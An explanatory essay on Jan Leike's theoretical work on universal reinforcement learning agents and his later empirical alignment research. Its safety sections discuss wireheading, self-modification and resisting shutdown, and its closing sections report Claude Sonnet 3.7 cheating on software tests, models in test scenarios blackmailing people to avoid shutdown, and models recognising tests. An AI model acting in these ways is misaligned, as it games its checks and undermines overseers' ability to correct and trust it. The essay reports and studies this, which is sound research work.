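A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a reward of 1 if the sides match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and player 2 always shows heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if both are Bayesians with dogmatic priors in favour of their current strategies, neither will ever switch, because each gives so much weight to the possibility that switching would bring zero reward forever. Matching pennies has no such penalty, but the players don't know that this is the game.

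Thompson samplers come to choose heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often. A player that tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the other does, so a nearly optimal player's expected reward can't be much below 1/2. The two rewards always add up to 1, so neither player can expect much more than 1/2 either. If one player remained predictable, the other could exploit it and earn more.

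The general theorem covers any computable environment with any finite number of agents. If they all use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any given margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of its best reply to the others approaches one. The agents therefore converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof is short because, from one agent's point of view, the game and the other players are just another environment in the class, and Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal there. The agents may discount rewards differently and sample at different times, and they don't need to know that other agents exist. But they learn good replies only for situations that come up.

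This seems to conflict with a theorem by John Nachbar, which says that in many repeated games no class of policies can meet four conditions at once. The players must learn to predict each other, the class must allow simple changes such as swapping two actions, and each player must always have a nearly best reply in the class. Finally, for every randomised policy in the class, there must be a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised policy chooses with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class fails this last condition because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list of programs, so each one differs from this policy at some step.

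Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found another obstacle. If each payoff includes a small random real number, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Leike answers that his class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. This resolves the contradiction, but it also means the theorem does not apply to the games Foster and Young considered.

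Agents can converge to an equilibrium and still do badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, which gives each of them 1/4 per round instead of the 3/4 they would get if both cooperated. Thompson samplers may converge to this equilibrium, depending on their priors and on chance.

### Later corrections and extensions

Leike returned to the problem with Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They write that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which is about Bayesian players who know the game. They supply the missing construction and show that if Bayesians in a known repeated game can see each other's moves, they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium.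 The players do not need to explore artificially, or to know that the others are Bayesians, as the 2016 paper had assumed.

They also require the prior weights in Thompson sampling to add up to exactly 1, because otherwise a draw may fail to produce any environment and the agent gets stuck. Solomonoff's prior in its usual form adds up to less than 1. Another extension concerns agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them. Reflective oracles provide a class of policies that contains such agents.

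Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that real agents all use the same oracle. They suggest that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Solomonoff's prior favors this reasoning because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones. The agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each policy is the best reply given the agent's beliefs about itself and about how its choices correlate with those of others. This allows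 cooperation where a Nash equilibrium requires defection, but only if agents judge an action by what it reveals about the others as well as by what it causes.

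## What the theory offers AI safety, and Leike's later alignment work

Leike wrote the thesis to understand machines that surpass humans in general intelligence, and said he was not trying to make AI more capable. Nobody knew in 2016 how such machines would work, so he wanted a theory that assumed as little as possible about them. He treated AIXI as a description that leaves out all the engineering, and warned against using it as a blueprint. Neural networks already outperformed the programs built to approximate AIXI.

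The thesis ends with the risk that such machines would decide humanity's future, much as humans now decide the fate of chimpanzees. Leike wrote that nobody knew how to align them with human values "even in theory", and that a solution in principle would be a crucial first step. He compared such a solution to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which described a program that searches the tree of possible moves to a fixed depth, assuming each side picks its best move. A search deep enough to play perfectly is still infeasible, but Shannon showed that computers could in principle win, which not everyone believed. Deep Blue used the same kind of search to beat Kasparov in 1997.

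The comparison with Shannon makes the theory look a little better than it is, because Shannon knew what counts as winning at chess, while Leike ends his chapter on optimality still asking what a good criterion for a general agent would be.

Researchers had already used the framework to study several safety problems. In one, an agent that can alter its own hardware may get more reward by tampering with the reward signal than by doing its task. This is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains. Researchers had also studied when an agent would rewrite its own program (self-modification) and how to stop it from learning to resist being switched off (interruptibility). Leike also lists studies of value learning, memory manipulation and personal identity.

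### Regret and irreversible mistakes

The thesis's own results bear most directly on mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Leike measures their cost by regret, which is the reward an agent can expect to lose by not knowing its environment in advance:

regret after m steps = highest possible expected total reward − the agent's expected total reward.

These totals are undiscounted. Researchers call a class of problems learnable if some agent's regret grows more slowly than m on every problem in the class, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero.

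The class of all computable environments is not learnable in this sense. It contains two versions of the heaven-or-hell world, one in which action α leads to hell and one in which β does. An agent that takes α first with probability p has a regret of about p·m in one version and (1 − p)·m in the other. In at least one version it loses half or more of the available reward, and it can't recover that loss by learning afterwards.

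Leike therefore adds a recoverability assumption. Suppose one agent acts optimally from the start, while another follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward shrinks to zero as t grows.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting as well as on the world. Suppose the worst mistake leaves the agent without reward for ten steps, after which it can again earn 1 per step. With a constant discount factor of 0.95, the mistake always lowers value by about 0.40, so the environment is not recoverable. If the weight of step t is e^(−√t)/√t instead, the effective horizon grows with time, and the same mistake lowers value by about 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000.

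Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, which means its regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, m. Thompson sampling is one such policy. The theorem requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase and that, as with BayesExp, the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. It also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

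### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Asymptotic optimality doesn't require recoverability, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent stuck in hell counts as optimal, since all its actions are equally bad. Leike also saw a problem in that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

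Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action nine times and then gives it up for good. Some computable world is consistent with everything the agent has seen, but would give a reward of 1 per step forever after a tenth attempt. In that world, the agent falls short of the best value at every later opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never give the action up for good. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

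The agent can escape this fate only if the danger eventually moves out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself. They also assume that the agent can't keep earning close to the maximum reward forever in the true world, since an agent that found such a reward might safely stop exploring.

They prove this for strongly optimal agents, and a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal ones. They count Thompson sampling among the weakly optimal agents, although Leike had proved only that it is optimal in mean and had left open whether it is weakly optimal. The basic argument still applies to optimality in mean if the dangerous action is always available. If an agent had a positive probability of permanently giving up that action, its expected loss in the imagined world would not shrink to zero.

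One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. Most people would call his choice sensible, and Cohen and colleagues also call it sensible for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great.

### Mentors and pessimism

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee usually acts like an ordinary Bayesian agent, but the more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its effective horizon is bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a small simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically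 optimal agents.

Mentee can still do something disastrous on its own initiative. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

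Suppose action A is worth 0.6 in every model, and action B is worth 0.9 in a model with 94 per cent of the weight and 0 in a model with the other 6 per cent. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses B, which is worth 0.846 on average. A 95 per cent pessimistic agent has to include both models, so it chooses A. A 90 per cent pessimistic agent ignores the less likely model and chooses B.

With a suitable class of models and enough pessimism, the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause a given event. The designers do not have to define the event, which is useful since they cannot list every possible disaster. The agent avoids new events because some model fits everything so far but predicts that the new event will end all reward. This is much like the threat in the dogmatic prior, used here to keep the agent cautious. The agent is also cautious about beneficial new events,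 so the mentor has to try them first. In practice, the agent is impossible to compute.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that earlier guarantees of this kind compare the agent with its mentor only from the state the agent has reached, which may already be ruined. They instead compare the two from the same starting state. Their agent asks for help when it meets a situation unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that both its regret relative to the mentor and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent and the number of states is infinite.

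Their guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, their bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the bound on average regret per step requires about four million times as many steps.

### An agent outside its own world

All the agents in the thesis act on their world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. This is a serious gap in a theory meant for safety, because wireheading and self-modification are possible only for an agent that is part of its world.

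The obvious repair is to have the agent assume that the same rules generate both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and test it in a world where the reward equals the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable, even though a human would see the pattern at once. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

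These failures occur when an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes these failures, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, the version that uses a reflective oracle. They call this approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", mainly because it is limit computable, but they concede a serious limitation. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would treat an agent that makes itself more intelligent.

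*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes self-predicting agents as a theoretical model for today's AI agents, since language models can also predict their own actions and observations. This similarity makes the theory more relevant to current systems, but it alone does not show that the theory's guarantees apply to them.

### Leike's move to experiments

The thesis takes the reward as given. Leike's later work is largely about where the reward should come from when people cannot write down exactly what they want. After six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined DeepMind, and in 2018 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he focused on teaching AI systems objectives that are hard to specify.

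In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. It is hard to write a good reward for this task by hand.

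*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, turned eight safety problems into small grid-based games. The agent sees a reward, but a hidden score also measures whether it does what its designers intended. Two leading learning algorithms of the time could not solve the games satisfactorily. Some of the games test interruptibility, self-modification and safe exploration. Two co-authors, Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau, had studied such questions in the theory of AIXI.

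*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed, but did not test, recursive reward modelling, a method for tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. People first train AI assistants on easier tasks, and the assistants then help them evaluate harder ones. A person judging a novel, for example, might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar.

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading its new superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align AI far more intelligent than humans. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the team's plan as first building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

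The team also studied whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as humans would have to do with a superhuman one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Leike and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much better than its supervisor, but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct answers. The methods recovered much less of the stronger model's ability at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

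Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That same month he joined Anthropic, where his team has worked on aligning an automated alignment researcher.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike writes that he was nervous in early 2025, when companies began to train language models much more heavily with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, which is similar to wireheading but milder. In test scenarios, most models of that period were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke it and another model that judges the outcome. By this measure, models became much better aligned within six months. Simple additions to the training data and reinforcement learning tasks reduced harmful actions by models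 working as agents to nearly zero in Anthropic's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but he thinks this explains little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. Still, Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use.

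### Theory first or experiment first?

In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike discussed his change of approach, why empirical safety research matters and how it led him to reward modelling. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that researchers finally had an approach "that we can actually iterate on". He did not abandon the theory entirely, and co-authored the later work on the grain of truth by Wyeth and colleagues. The gridworlds are another direct link to the questions in the thesis. But the experiments with human preferences and language models do not depend on the thesis's theorems, and their resemblance to the work on mentors does not show that one led to the other.

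The case for doing theory first is that it gives experiments a goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that without knowing which guarantees are possible, even empirical work is in a sense "deeply aimless". A general theorem can also show that a problem won't disappear as AI improves. For example, no agent, however well engineered, can be asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds and also avoid every trap.

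Leike argues for experiments because they have answered questions that theory left open. One such question was whether developers could keep models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he now has evidence that they can, at least so far. He also thinks that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Anthropic's models already write almost all of the alignment team's research code.

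He concedes that this evidence comes from models whose work people can still understand, and that aligning much more capable ones remains unsolved. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. A reader who replied to Leike's essay sees a difficulty with the plan. Human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one AI researcher may all make the same subtle mistake.

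The two approaches also require different things of people. Leike is optimistic partly because he thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it, so people or their AI assistants have to recognise bad results. Mentee's mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is an advantage in complex environments, where people may never stumble into a dangerous plan themselves but may fail to recognise one proposed by an AI.
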